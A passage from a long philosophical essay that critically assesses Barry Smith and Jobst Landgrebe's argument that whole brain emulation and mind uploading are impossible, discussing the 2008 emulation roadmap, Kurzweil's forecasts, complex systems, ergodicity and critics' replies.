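# Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe on transhumanism, mind uploading and whole brain emulation

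## The hope of living on in a computer, and two critics of it

Mind uploading is the supposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer, usually through a detailed software copy of that person's brain. Its advocates hope that uploaded people could outlive their bodies, perhaps forever. The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe argue that nobody will ever be uploaded. They argue that a computer can run only what someone has first modelled mathematically, and that brains are among the systems they call complex, which cannot be modelled adequately. Their argument does not rely on a soul or anything else outside physics.

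The dispute involves four notions that are easy to confuse. Transhumanism, the broadest, is the view that technology can and should take humans beyond their biological limits, including death. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) associate it with the expectation of new "post-human" beings. In one scenario they describe, people abandon their bodies and live forever in digital form. But someone who hopes only for drugs against ageing, or for implants that sharpen memory, is also a transhumanist.

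A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a brain detailed enough to do what that brain does. It need not be a copy of any particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out a scale of success on which a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of human beings. An "individual" emulation must also resemble one particular brain more closely than any other, and keep most of that brain's memories and skills.

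Mind uploading requires at least the individual kind of emulation, and arguably more. Sandberg and Bostrom put "personal identity emulation" at the top of their scale, where the copy really is the original person, or at least someone in whom that person survives. They list this criterion but do not examine it, because they consider it too poorly understood. An engineer could therefore meet every standard the roadmap examines without settling whether anybody had been uploaded.

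Digital immortality is the hope of living on forever as an upload. It requires the upload to keep running, so an upload that worked for a week and then failed would be successful but not immortal. Sandberg and Bostrom use the phrase in quotation marks and on the conditions that emulating particular brains proves possible and affordable and that someone answers the worries about identity.

### The 2008 roadmap

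The roadmap came out of a workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007. It is now eighteen years old and was offered as a first draft about a technology that existed only in theory, but it is still worth knowing in some detail because it breaks the project into steps and states its assumptions openly.

Technicians would first scan a brain by fixing it chemically, cutting it into pieces small enough to image, and recording its structure. Since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, the workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then build a model from the images by correcting distortions, tracing cells across the cuts, identifying cell types and synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), and estimating the numbers needed to model how each part behaves. Finally, a computer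 would run the model with a simulated body and possibly a simulated environment.

Even the enthusiasts disagreed about how detailed the model must be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most participants chose levels four to six. A model at level four tracks which neurons fire and how their synapses change, and one at level six also tracks electrical currents, ion channels and chemical concentrations inside each compartment of a cell. Two participants thought a less detailed model might be enough, while two others suspected that the first emulations would have to include the states of protein complexes.

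In the roadmap, "emulation" means a model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a system, whereas a simulation may match only its outward results. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same disturbances, not that it do exactly what the original goes on to do.

Two of the roadmap's assumptions matter most for what follows. The first is that copying a brain does not require understanding how it produces intelligence. An inventory of its parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment would be enough. The second is "scale separation", which means that below some level of detail, smaller events make no difference to larger ones. Lasers have this property, so physicists can model their light without following every atom, but turbulent fluids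 do not. Sandberg and Bostrom do not claim to know whether brains have it, and they accept that a proof that brains lack it would show whole brain emulation to be infeasible.

### Kurzweil's dates

The roadmap's authors were cautious about timing. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s, has for decades been giving dates for several developments, only one of which is uploading.

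The oldest prediction is about AI itself. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, would arrive by 2029, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025). Kurzweil (2005) made much the same prediction in *A singularity q + a*, where he said nonbiological intelligence would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century. He has not changed the date since. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian report of September 2026, still gives his date as 2029.

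Kurzweil has also kept to 2045 as his date for the Singularity. Landgrebe and Smith use that word for a supposed point after which AI progress becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. Kurzweil more often describes it as humans merging with AI. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports an October 2025 lecture in which he said that robots the size of molecules would enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud, and that by 2045 human intelligence would have grown a millionfold. In this account, the biological brain stays in place, with a great deal of computing attached to it.

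Kurzweil also predicts that medicine will extend the life of the body, which would not require copying a brain. He uses "longevity escape velocity" to mean the point at which medical progress gives back at least a year of life expectancy for every year a person lives. Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the end of ageing* quotes his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which put this at around 2030 for the most diligent and best-informed people. In the 2025 lecture the date was roughly 2032, and Ynetnews gave the same year in July 2026. An undated interview, BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, gives a range of 2029 to 2035. "I don't guarantee immortality," Kurzweil told NPR in the interview that Jefferson Public Radio carried, and people who had stopped ageing could still die in accidents or of infections.

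Uploading has the least settled date of Kurzweil's predictions, and the evidence for it is mostly second-hand. Kushner's *When Humans & Machines Merge*, an older magazine profile, reports that Kurzweil expects people to back up the information in their brains as they back up their computers. ScienceBlog's *Are cyborgs near?*, an undated blog post, reports a forecast that uploading would be possible by the 2030s. If the extracts in liveforever.club's *The Singularity Is Nearer* are accurate, the 2024 book predicts that in the early 2040s nanobots will enter a living person's brain and copy all the data behind that person's memories and personality. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, presents the claim more tentatively, as something that may one day be possible. On this evidence, the predicted date for uploading is now perhaps a decade later, while the 2029 and 2045 dates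 have not changed. MIT News's account of the 2025 lecture mentions longevity and merging with AI but not copying a mind.

### Smith, Landgrebe and the record of their argument

Smith is an ontologist. Ontology is the philosophical study of what kinds of things there are. In Smith's applied work, it also means classifying the things in a field such as medicine so that different databases describe them the same way. He studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford, took his doctorate at Manchester in 1976, and is a professor of philosophy at the University at Buffalo, where he also holds posts in biomedical informatics, computer science and neurology. His work led to an international standard for ontologies, ISO/IEC 21838.

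Landgrebe is a physician and biochemist by training. He told Dormehl (2022), in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that he took up mathematics to interpret the data from his own experiments and kept finding that the methods did not fit the biology. In his mid-thirties he left research for the software business, where he says he found the same mismatch. He founded Cognotekt, a German company that since 2013 has supplied AI systems for work such as insurance claims and medical billing. When customers asked him for chatbots, he told them that chatbots would not work. The interview appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and as commercial advice the remark was soon out of date. It reflects a scepticism that comes from building models rather than from a distaste for AI. He and Smith both call themselves optimists about AI for narrow tasks.

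Smith and Landgrebe began with a joint paper on why neural networks fail to model language. Smith had extended the reasoning to uploading before their book came out. On 14 October 2020 he gave a lecture at a Buffalo centre for medical ethics, recorded in Romanell Center's *The Impossibility of Digital Immortality* (2020), and on 30 October he spoke under the same title to an online seminar in Austria. According to the abstract in the University of Innsbruck's *DiSCourse Seminar with Barry Smith* (2020), AI software has to conform to a mathematical model, but nobody can create such models of biological and other complex systems, so there are limits to what anyone can hope for from whole brain emulation, brain enhancement and digital immortality.

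The book followed in August 2022. It is mainly a critique of AGI, and it discusses brain emulation at the start of chapter 9. Chapter 12, "Digital immortality", is about thirty pages long, with more than twenty in a section called "What is a mind?" and about five in one called "Transhumanism". In their introduction, Landgrebe and Smith say they deal with the transhumanists' writings on digital immortality "by way of light relief".

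The verdict on immortality seems to be more than an afterthought, since Smith draws it directly from the modelling argument in the 2020 abstract. It also needs fewer premises than the book's verdict on AGI. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith must add that emulating the human brain and nervous system is the only way to build it, which many AI researchers would reject. The usual proposal for uploading already relies on emulation. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that no brain can be emulated, uploading by that route is impossible whether or not AGI is.

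They have continued to argue the case since. *Intelligence. And what computers still can’t do* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2024) answers a set of papers on the book in the journal *Cosmos+Taxis*. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument, adds a chapter on the status of physics, and renumbers and renames the immortality chapter, which is now chapter 13, "Transhumanism, simulation and Uploading". Their latest paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026), is also chiefly about AGI, but one of the objections it answers is that a brain is a physical system and that a powerful enough computer could therefore simulate it. They reply that faster machines would not help because the model is missing.

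### Three senses of "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith explain in the 2022 book what they mean by "never". They call something technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, and give the example of a controlled fusion reactor that yields more energy than it consumes. A new invention can make such things possible, and they say they discuss this kind of impossibility only where transhumanists and their allies promote an idea as though the technology already existed. They cite a 2013 claim that software in this century makes it possible to separate minds from bodies.

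Physical impossibility is a conflict with the laws of nature. Their illustration is the scallop theorem, according to which, as they put it, nothing can swim forward in a very viscous fluid. (The theorem is narrower than that. It rules out progress by a stroke that looks the same when run backwards, like the opening and closing of a scallop's shell, and bacteria get around it by rotating a corkscrew-shaped tail.)

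They mainly mean mathematical impossibility, where the mathematics itself rules out a solution to a precisely stated problem, so better data, better machines or cleverer people would not help. One of their two examples is the halting problem, which is to find a procedure that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. The other is the n-body problem, which is to find a formula that describes how several bodies move under one another's gravity.

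These examples support different conclusions about brains. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. No neat formula solves the n-body problem in general, yet computers work out the motions step by step, closely enough to steer spacecraft. An emulator would also work step by step, so if the brain is like the n-body problem, the lack of a formula for it would not prevent a computer from running a copy of it.

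Landgrebe and Smith's other remarks do not all fit the third sense either. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. He does not expect one, but no revolution, however great, would solve the halting problem. He also told Dormehl that scientists lack the imaging equipment to capture most of what happens at the finest levels of the brain and will probably never have it, which is a point about instruments. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say they do not consider the dynamics of a complex system uncomputable once someone knows them. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations, the parameters and the starting conditions. Whether that is true depends partly on what scientists can measure and find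 out, so a mathematical proof alone could not settle it.

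## Why they say a brain cannot be modelled

In the foreword to the 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith put their case against brain emulation in four steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

- B1. To emulate a system in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and central nervous system, is a complex system.
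- B4. Therefore nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.

B4 follows from the other three only if "such a model" means the same thing in B1 and B2. Weather services have a model that predicts tomorrow's rain but none that predicts rain on a given afternoon next month. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to say how good an emulator's predictions must be and show that no model of a brain could be that good.

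### Logic systems and adequate models

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems. A logic system is something like a simple device, which engineers design so that physics and logic are enough to work out what it will do. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) add that its phase space, the set of all states it can be in, is fixed. This space has one dimension for each variable that describes the system. A logic system also works in much the same way wherever it is, as a car does on any ground it was built for. Even a very large system can be a logic system. They class the language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as complicated but not complex.

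Some things belong to both classes, depending on what one asks about them. In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith treat a steam engine as a logic system when they consider its main function, and as a complex system when they consider how energy dissipates in the boiler. Phones and laptops dissipate energy too, but Landgrebe and Smith set this aside because it seldom affects what the devices are for. Similarly, some of what happens in a brain must matter to thought, and some may matter no more than the heat of a laptop. We cannot tell which processes matter just by calling the brain a complex system.

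The kind of model they say nobody can have is "synoptic and adequate". Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes their definitions. A synoptic model is one that someone can use to engineer a system or to emulate its behaviour. It is adequate, relative to a list of requirements, if the resulting machine or emulation meets all of them. An adequate model may be only approximate, provided its errors make no difference to those requirements. (They deny a charge by another critic, Bill Rapaport, that they demand a perfect emulation.)

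On this definition, B2 is neither true nor false until someone specifies the requirements. Landgrebe and Smith accept that useful partial models of complex systems exist. The book mentions models of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act in the body, and in 2026 they add language models, which they regard as good models of mostly correct syntax. But they rule out a model of everything a brain does. They say intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system working, since intoxication or a neurological illness can disturb one part and seriously damage the rest. That dependence alone does not rule out a model, because a car also stops when its fuel pump fails, and engineers can model cars.

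### Seven properties

The book lists seven properties of complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith say that human intelligence has them all. One property is "evolutionary character", which means that new parts appear, old ones vanish, and the ways they interact can change. The 2021 paper gives the example of a child who learns to walk or swim, and whose new behaviour can only be described with new variables. Another property is that interactions depend on the kinds of element taking part. Mass, position and velocity are enough to describe how planets move under gravity. But when a cell modifies a protein by phosphorylation, the protein, the enzyme that attaches the phosphate and the molecule that supplies it all do different jobs.

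"Force overlay" means that several of the four basic forces of physics act together. When someone stands up, gravity pulls blood towards the legs while electrical signals in the nerves tighten the vessels, so that enough blood reaches the brain. Complex systems are also "driven", which means that energy from outside keeps them from settling into equilibrium. The brain gets its energy from the oxygen and glucose in the blood, and fails within minutes without them.

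Context-dependence means that the parts of a system, and how they behave, change with the surroundings. The system's boundary changes too, since the oxygen in a breath belongs first to the air and then to the body. The 2021 paper describes a housefly whose behaviour becomes erratic when it is stuck behind a window pane. Chaos means that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Simon suggests that a slightly stronger link between two neurons might change a few decisions and lead to very different behaviour later on.

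The remaining property, non-ergodicity, means roughly that an average over many possible histories is a poor guide to any single one. The brain of someone who grew up speaking Hungarian will probably never enter states that are ordinary in a Thai speaker's brain. The argument in the 2026 paper depends mostly on this property.

Brains may not have all seven properties. Simon questions whether they show force overlay in any sense that matters, and the doubt seems fair, because nuclear forces hold atoms together in a brain just as they do in a brick. He also says that modelling and brain imaging suggest chaos, or weak chaos, in the cortex in some cases, but that the brain may work best near the border between order and chaos, not beyond it. He still grants B3 for the sake of argument.

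A bigger difficulty is how many of the properties a system needs to count as complex. Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of them is enough and that logic systems have none. An anonymous reader's review of the book, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), gives the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, as an intuitive example of complexity. It is chaotic, so nobody can predict the motion of a real one for long. But its equations take up a few lines, any laptop can run them, and the simulated pendulum moves much as real ones do. If one property is enough, the double pendulum is a complex system that students routinely model, and B2 is false as it stands.

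Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the model is inadequate because it cannot predict where this particular pendulum will be in a few minutes. An emulated brain would then fail only if it too had to predict what one particular brain will do, which the 2008 roadmap did not require. Alternatively, they could follow Simon and read B2 as a claim about systems with all seven properties. The pendulum is then no counterexample, but somebody has to show that the properties together rule out an adequate model, when some of them alone do not.

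Chaos, at least, is sometimes manageable. The n-body problem can be chaotic, yet Simon points out that NASA has brought samples home from one asteroid and knocked another off its path. Landgrebe and Smith treat the solar system as a natural system that is close to being a logic system. That is reasonable, but it means that a natural system can be close enough to a logic system for practical purposes. The dispute is over whether a brain is close enough to be emulated.

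### Turbulence in the blood and the brain

Turbulence matters to Landgrebe and Smith because it seems to be a clear example of what they say about brains. A turbulent flow obeys the laws of physics, and physicists have long had the Navier–Stokes equations to describe it, but they still cannot predict in detail what it will do next. The book has an appendix on the mathematics. According to the book's foreword, two 1941 papers by the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov raised hopes of understanding turbulence mathematically, but physicists later gave up those hopes.

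When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with thinking, Landgrebe and Smith answered that the vessels that feed the neurons are full of turbulence. They added that the spread of electric currents through the brain, which they consider a major foundation of consciousness, resembles turbulence at the smallest scale. They said that nobody has even begun to model these things mathematically.

Most of the evidence on blood flow is against them. A 2023 review, *Role of blood flow in endothelial functionality*, describes the flow in most of the circulation as laminar (smooth and layered). It becomes disturbed only in a few places, such as branching points, badly narrowed arteries and aneurysms. Whether a flow turns turbulent depends largely on the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the fluid and the width of the pipe. Turbulence is therefore least likely in the finest vessels, where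 neurons get their oxygen.

Saqr, Tupin and colleagues (2020) dissent in *Physiologic blood flow is turbulent*, arguing that even healthy flow in the main arteries is turbulent, in a broader sense of the word than usual. They took a standard exact solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for pulsing flow in a tube, used realistic heartbeats as input, and compared the result with ultrasound of the carotid arteries of two volunteers, both co-authors. They report sensitivity to starting conditions, instability, and energy passing from larger whirls to smaller ones in both the solution and the measurements. Sensitivity to starting conditions is hard to believe for the exact solution, which is a sum of waves that repeats with every beat, because a signal that repeats exactly is not chaotic. Even if they are right, the turbulence would come from a formula published in the 1950s, so it could hardly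 be an example of something without a mathematical model. Saqr and colleagues also cite computer simulations of turbulent flow in narrowed carotid arteries.

The electrical claim has more support. In *The turbulent brain*, Deco, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026) agree that the brain is turbulent, but they locate the turbulence in the way neighbouring regions fall in and out of step, not in the brain's fluids. This movement produces patterns like whirlpools. They also modelled the turbulence using functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They treated 1,000 regions of the cortex as linked oscillators, then derived a simpler set of equations for 100 regions. With the help of a second statistical method, the model predicted people's scores for general cognitive ability better than chance. It also distinguished resting brains from brains working on a task.

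A model of 100 regions is very far from an emulation, and it does not describe single neurons. Deco and colleagues point to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical activity of a nerve cell but often take too much computing to solve for a large network. Landgrebe and Smith say in the book that the standard neuroscience textbook has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. That may be so, but the field has had equations for nerve signals since 1952. It still lacks a model of the whole brain that is good enough to run as a person, but this is a weaker objection than saying it has no model at all.

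### A gamble that most players lose

Landgrebe and Smith's most formal argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over time along one history equals its average over all possible histories at one time. They give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which each molecule is, over time, equally likely to be anywhere. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average over time never settles to a fixed value.

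They illustrate the difference with a gamble taken from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

After 100 rounds, players have an average of 1.05 to the power 100, or about 131 times their stake. The typical player wins 50 rounds, loses 50, and ends with about 0.005 of the stake, or roughly 50 pence from £100. Only about 14 players in 100 finish ahead, since that takes at least 56 wins, and about one in 100 does as well as the average or better. A few very lucky players end up with nearly all the money.

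A machine learning program adjusts its parameters to minimise its average error on a set of examples. That average is a good guide to later errors only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples, so that each kind of case turns up about as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith say that non-ergodic processes break this condition, because later data will include cases that the training data lacked. Human beings and their surroundings are both non-ergodic, so in their view nobody can collect an adequate sample of human behaviour to train a model on. The 2021 paper calls such samples "never representative", and the book refers to a "constantly changing, evasive distribution".

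The gamble does not support this step. It is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code simulate it perfectly. Anyone who recorded the result of each round could also learn the two multipliers from past data, and would soon find that each comes up about half the time, because the coin tosses are ergodic even though the player's wealth is not. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", by which they mean that real ones lack its regularity. In that case, real systems are hard to model because of their irregularity, not because of non-ergodicity by itself.

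A process can be non-ergodic even if its laws never change, so Smith and Landgrebe are wrong to treat non-ergodicity as the same thing as a shift in the data. For example, someone might pick one of two bent coins at random and toss it forever. One coin lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. This process is non-ergodic because the share of heads in a single history will approach either 70% or 30%, while the average over all histories is 50%. But the chosen coin never changes, so a record of its early tosses is a good guide to how often it will land heads later.

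People and the situations they meet change, so training data do miss things, whether or not ergodicity is the reason. But the 2026 paper shows only that a small error in training gives "no guarantee" of later success, and a model without that guarantee may still succeed. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith inferred from the same reasoning that programs trained on recorded conversations would soon fail to meet basic human expectations in a conversation. Large language models have made that claim hard to defend, although Landgrebe and Smith still deny that chatbots truly converse.

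An argument about training data also does not apply to uploading as the 2008 roadmap describes it, because the roadmap starts from a scan of the brain rather than samples of anybody's behaviour. The argument does count against a chatbot trained on a dead person's letters.

In their 2021 paper, Smith and Landgrebe argue that a model needs a fixed set of variables, or phase space, whereas the variables of a complex system appear and disappear. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who describes a person by skills and habits. It is less serious for a program that tracks cells, because software can add an entry when a synapse forms and delete it when the synapse disappears. Somebody who accepts the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a conjecture that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, might simulate the particles instead. The set of variables becomes steadier at each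 finer level, but there are vastly more of them to measure, so the problem is again how to obtain the data.

### A short argument, and the game of life

Landgrebe and Smith also give a shorter argument for B2, in a passage of the book that Simon quotes. They say that any program is a combination of a few basic mathematical functions, and that any such combination is a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex system. A running program is just a process inside the computer, which is also a logic system. It is not part of the complex system it approximates. They conclude that no program can be a synoptic and adequate model of a complex system.

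Simon replies that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. A running program is a process in a logic system, but it may represent something that is not one, much as a flat map can represent mountains. He adds that the argument would also make some computer programs impossible to model, such as the game of life. This is a grid of squares, each "alive" or "dead", in which a simple rule works out every square's next state from its neighbours, but in general one has to run the game to see what it will do. If an adequate model must predict a system without running a full simulation of it, then some computer programs have no adequate model either, so a system that is impossible to model in that sense may still run on a computer.

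Landgrebe and Smith answered that the game of life does not model complex systems. They said its output can resemble that of complex systems in some respects, just as ChatGPT's output resembles a person's, but producing a resemblance is not creating a complex system. This misses Simon's point, which was about representing a complex system, not making one. They also gave as their reason that mathematics cannot model complex systems, but this is B2, the claim the short argument was meant to prove. They would have a better case if they said that an upload has to be a mind and not merely represent one. But that is an argument about minds, and it would apply even if a perfect model of the brain existed.

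In a review of the book for Philosophie.ch, Simon goes further and suggests that some programs have the seven properties themselves. For example, a neural network's parameters keep changing during training, and the process is non-ergodic because it can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never reach the others. Landgrebe and Smith say that one property is enough to make a system complex, so by their rule a training run on a computer would be a complex system.

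Simon sets the short argument aside and says that the real support for B2 is the long survey in chapter 8 of the first edition (chapter 9 of the second). There Landgrebe and Smith go through the available ways of modelling complex systems, from neural networks to models of evolution and entropy, and conclude that all of them fail. Simon finds the survey strong enough to grant B2 for the sake of argument. He notes that some questions about dynamical systems are provably undecidable, although it is not clear that a useful model would ever have to answer them.

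Landgrebe and Smith are confident that methods nobody has yet invented will fail too, and they compare AGI, which they think would require a brain emulation, to a perpetual motion machine. But physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking at its design because the laws of thermodynamics apply to every machine, whereas a survey of modelling methods covers only those that exist. The most striking failure so far is likewise limited as evidence. Biologists have mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but a reviewer on Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet model its behaviour. This is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to build an emulation, but it doesn't rule out that better measurements of the worm's cells would be enough.

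## Whether an emulation must predict the brain it copies

According to premise B1, emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the reasoning with a parrot. Plain English is enough to describe how a parrot looks for food, but explaining its behaviour requires more, and predicting it requires a causal model, which has to be mathematical.

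"Predict" could mean computing a brain's next state from its present state and sensory input, or forecasting what a particular person will do next Tuesday. An emulator has to compute the next state many times a second, but it is not obvious that it ever has to forecast what the person will do. A simulated double pendulum only computes the next state. B1 is plausible if it requires a rule that gives the next step, but doubtful if it requires a forecast.

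### The argument from physics

Anyone who accepts the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle will say that a computer can simulate a brain, because brains are physical systems. David Deutsch proposed the principle in 1985 with a quantum computer in mind, because he had shown that ordinary computers cannot strictly satisfy it for quantum systems. Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument in their 2026 paper. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system at time t is ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0), where ψ(0) is the starting state and ħ is a constant of nature. H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's total energy and determines how it changes. Given H and the starting state of a brain, a quantum computer could calculate the later states to any desired precision.

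Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that physicists have only incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. This is fair, so nobody can use the principle to prove that brain emulation is possible. But Landgrebe and Smith want to show that emulation is impossible, and the principle may be true even though it is unproven.

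They also say that nobody could supply the inputs. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the calculation would need the Hamiltonian and starting state for all of them and for the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody is going to measure all that, but only someone building a brain from its particles up would need to. The particles in warm tissue jostle constantly while people stay much the same from one second to the next, so most of this detail probably makes no lasting difference to what a person remembers or can do. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap hoped to go no deeper than cells and their parts, and neither the physics argument nor the number of particles shows whether they can.

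Finally, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory, meaning one of many possible courses of events, and would not forecast what happens in an open environment. That is true, but a living person also follows one trajectory and cannot forecast the world. An exact simulation of a brain would be an emulation if anything is, so their reply counts against B1 in its forecasting sense.

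### From "in principle" to "in practice"

In the same paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that "in-principle simulability" is compatible with their thesis, which they base on the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. This fits badly with their book's main sense of "impossible", which excludes things that can't be done only because of shortcomings in data or in human brains.

If nobody can measure a brain's starting state, that is a shortcoming in the data. The 2026 paper also says that the human mind probably cannot create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, which would be a shortcoming in human brains. The lack of equations could be a mathematical impossibility in the book's sense only if somebody proved that no suitable equations exist.

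Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist at Smith's university, had already pointed to this gap in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot", which means that no method known today can model complex systems, from a "Logical Cannot", which means that no such method can exist. The standard proof about the halting problem establishes a logical "cannot" by supposing that a program can decide whether any program halts, then deriving a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. He notes that its claim that nobody can model the central nervous system refers to "any existing form of mathematics", and that it appeals to the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. He says physicists could have argued the same way about physics before Newton and Leibniz.

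If emulation is impossible only in practice, it may still remain impossible forever, which would disappoint people who hope to be uploaded as much as a theorem would. But experiments can count against a claim of practical impossibility, which they could never do against a theorem. In *Everything and more*, Mandelbaum (2022) also separates what is possible in practice from what is possible in principle. He says emulation is credible in principle if the mind is a kind of computation, and that a well-funded project to map the brain's connections makes it look feasible in practice. But he thinks this optimism may be misplaced, and he is sceptical about immortality through uploading.

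### Whether a rough copy would do

Rapaport also objects that an imperfect emulation might be good enough. He quotes the book's statement that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that takes over complex tasks from people, and asks whether people in those situations make exact predictions themselves. Landgrebe and Smith also require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport would settle for fewer serious accidents than human drivers have.

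Landgrebe and Smith deny asking for perfection. They answered that people do not understand how even a parrot copes with a new situation, and so have no idea how to produce an emulation "at any level of exactness". But that is a claim about what scientists know how to do at present, so it again uses "cannot" in Rapaport's epistemic sense.

According to another passage that Rapaport quotes, approximations must fail because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". This effect of chaos would rule out emulation if the copy had to keep doing what the original does. But two physically identical brains placed in slightly different rooms would also come to behave differently, and both would still be working brains.

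Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate only relative to a list of requirements, so someone must specify those requirements. For AGI they do so themselves, asking for a machine that copes with the world about as well as people do. For an upload, the requirements could differ depending on who wants it. A pharmacologist might need only a brain that reacts to a drug as human brains do. A widow might want the upload to have her husband's memories and sense of humour, while the husband might have wanted to wake up as the upload.

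In their published replies to other critics, Landgrebe and Smith accept that engineers do not always need a mathematical model. They say that engineers must be able to test a machine, but that the test need not be mathematical. Their example is the slowing of a car or aeroplane by the friction of its tyres, which they say has no mathematical model. This weakens the general idea behind B1 but helps the case for emulation only a little, because a real tyre produces friction without a model, whereas a simulated neuron does nothing until someone has written a rule for it.

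Rapaport's objection also supports AI more than it supports uploading. He wants a machine whose abilities fall somewhere within the human range, and he thinks a simulation that reaches the right results by its own methods may be enough. He says there is no "generic brain", so a full emulation would have to copy a particular person's. He complains that the book asks for an understanding of individual human beings, not just human beings in general, which he considers out of place in a debate about AGI. But uploading does require an understanding of the individual, because it is meant to reproduce a particular person.

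### One brain, or one of its kind

Jonathan Simon's objection in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* rests on the difference between one particular thing, which philosophers call a "token", and the kind it belongs to, its "type". Nobody can predict days ahead exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but meteorologists can build a model hurricane that does the sorts of things hurricanes do. Simon thinks brains may be similar. No model could be guaranteed to make every choice he would make, especially a hard choice with little to go on, but a model might still be a representative example of a human-level mind.

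He adds that artificial neural networks have the same limitation. Without a particular network's exact parameters, nobody can build a copy that always behaves as the original does. So the difficulty of copying one brain perfectly does not show that brains work in a way computers cannot.

Simon also considers that simulated minds might behave a little differently from human ones. He compares them to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer. Hip-hop producers still made music with it. Simon argues that anyone who says a digital mind is not intelligent has to show that the differences matter to intelligence, not merely that they exist.

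In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith dispute a separate argument of Simon's about how people cope with an unpredictable world, and say they never put it forward in the form he gives. They do not address the distinction between types and tokens. They could have answered that meteorologists can simulate a typical hurricane only because they have equations for air and water, and that nobody has the equivalent for a brain. That would be reasonable, but it would defend B2, not B1. Simon's point that a model can be good without forecasting what any particular brain will do still stands.

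An upload falls between his two cases. It would have to copy a particular person rather than a typical human mind, but it would not have to make every choice that person would have made. Weather forecasters often start a model from measurements of a real storm and run it many times with slightly different starting values, which gives them a range of paths the storm might take. A successful upload would be like one of those runs. It would start from a scan of one person's brain and carry on in a way that person might have. (Whether the person would survive as the copy is a separate question.) Such an upload would need much more data than an emulation of a typical brain, but it would not have to predict what the person would actually have done.

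### Testing a copy

If an emulation may diverge from the brain it copies, its makers need another way to judge its quality. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose large batteries of tests. They work at the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation devoted to minds that could run on something other than a brain. By "fidelity" they mean how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the original person, or of a standard brain used for comparison.

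Some of their tests measure network activity, specifically how often the simulated neurons fire, how regular the gaps between signals are, and how closely different cells fire in step. These tests can expose faults in the software. For example, if a program advances time in steps that are too long, neurons may fire in unison when real ones would not. Shorter steps remove the error.

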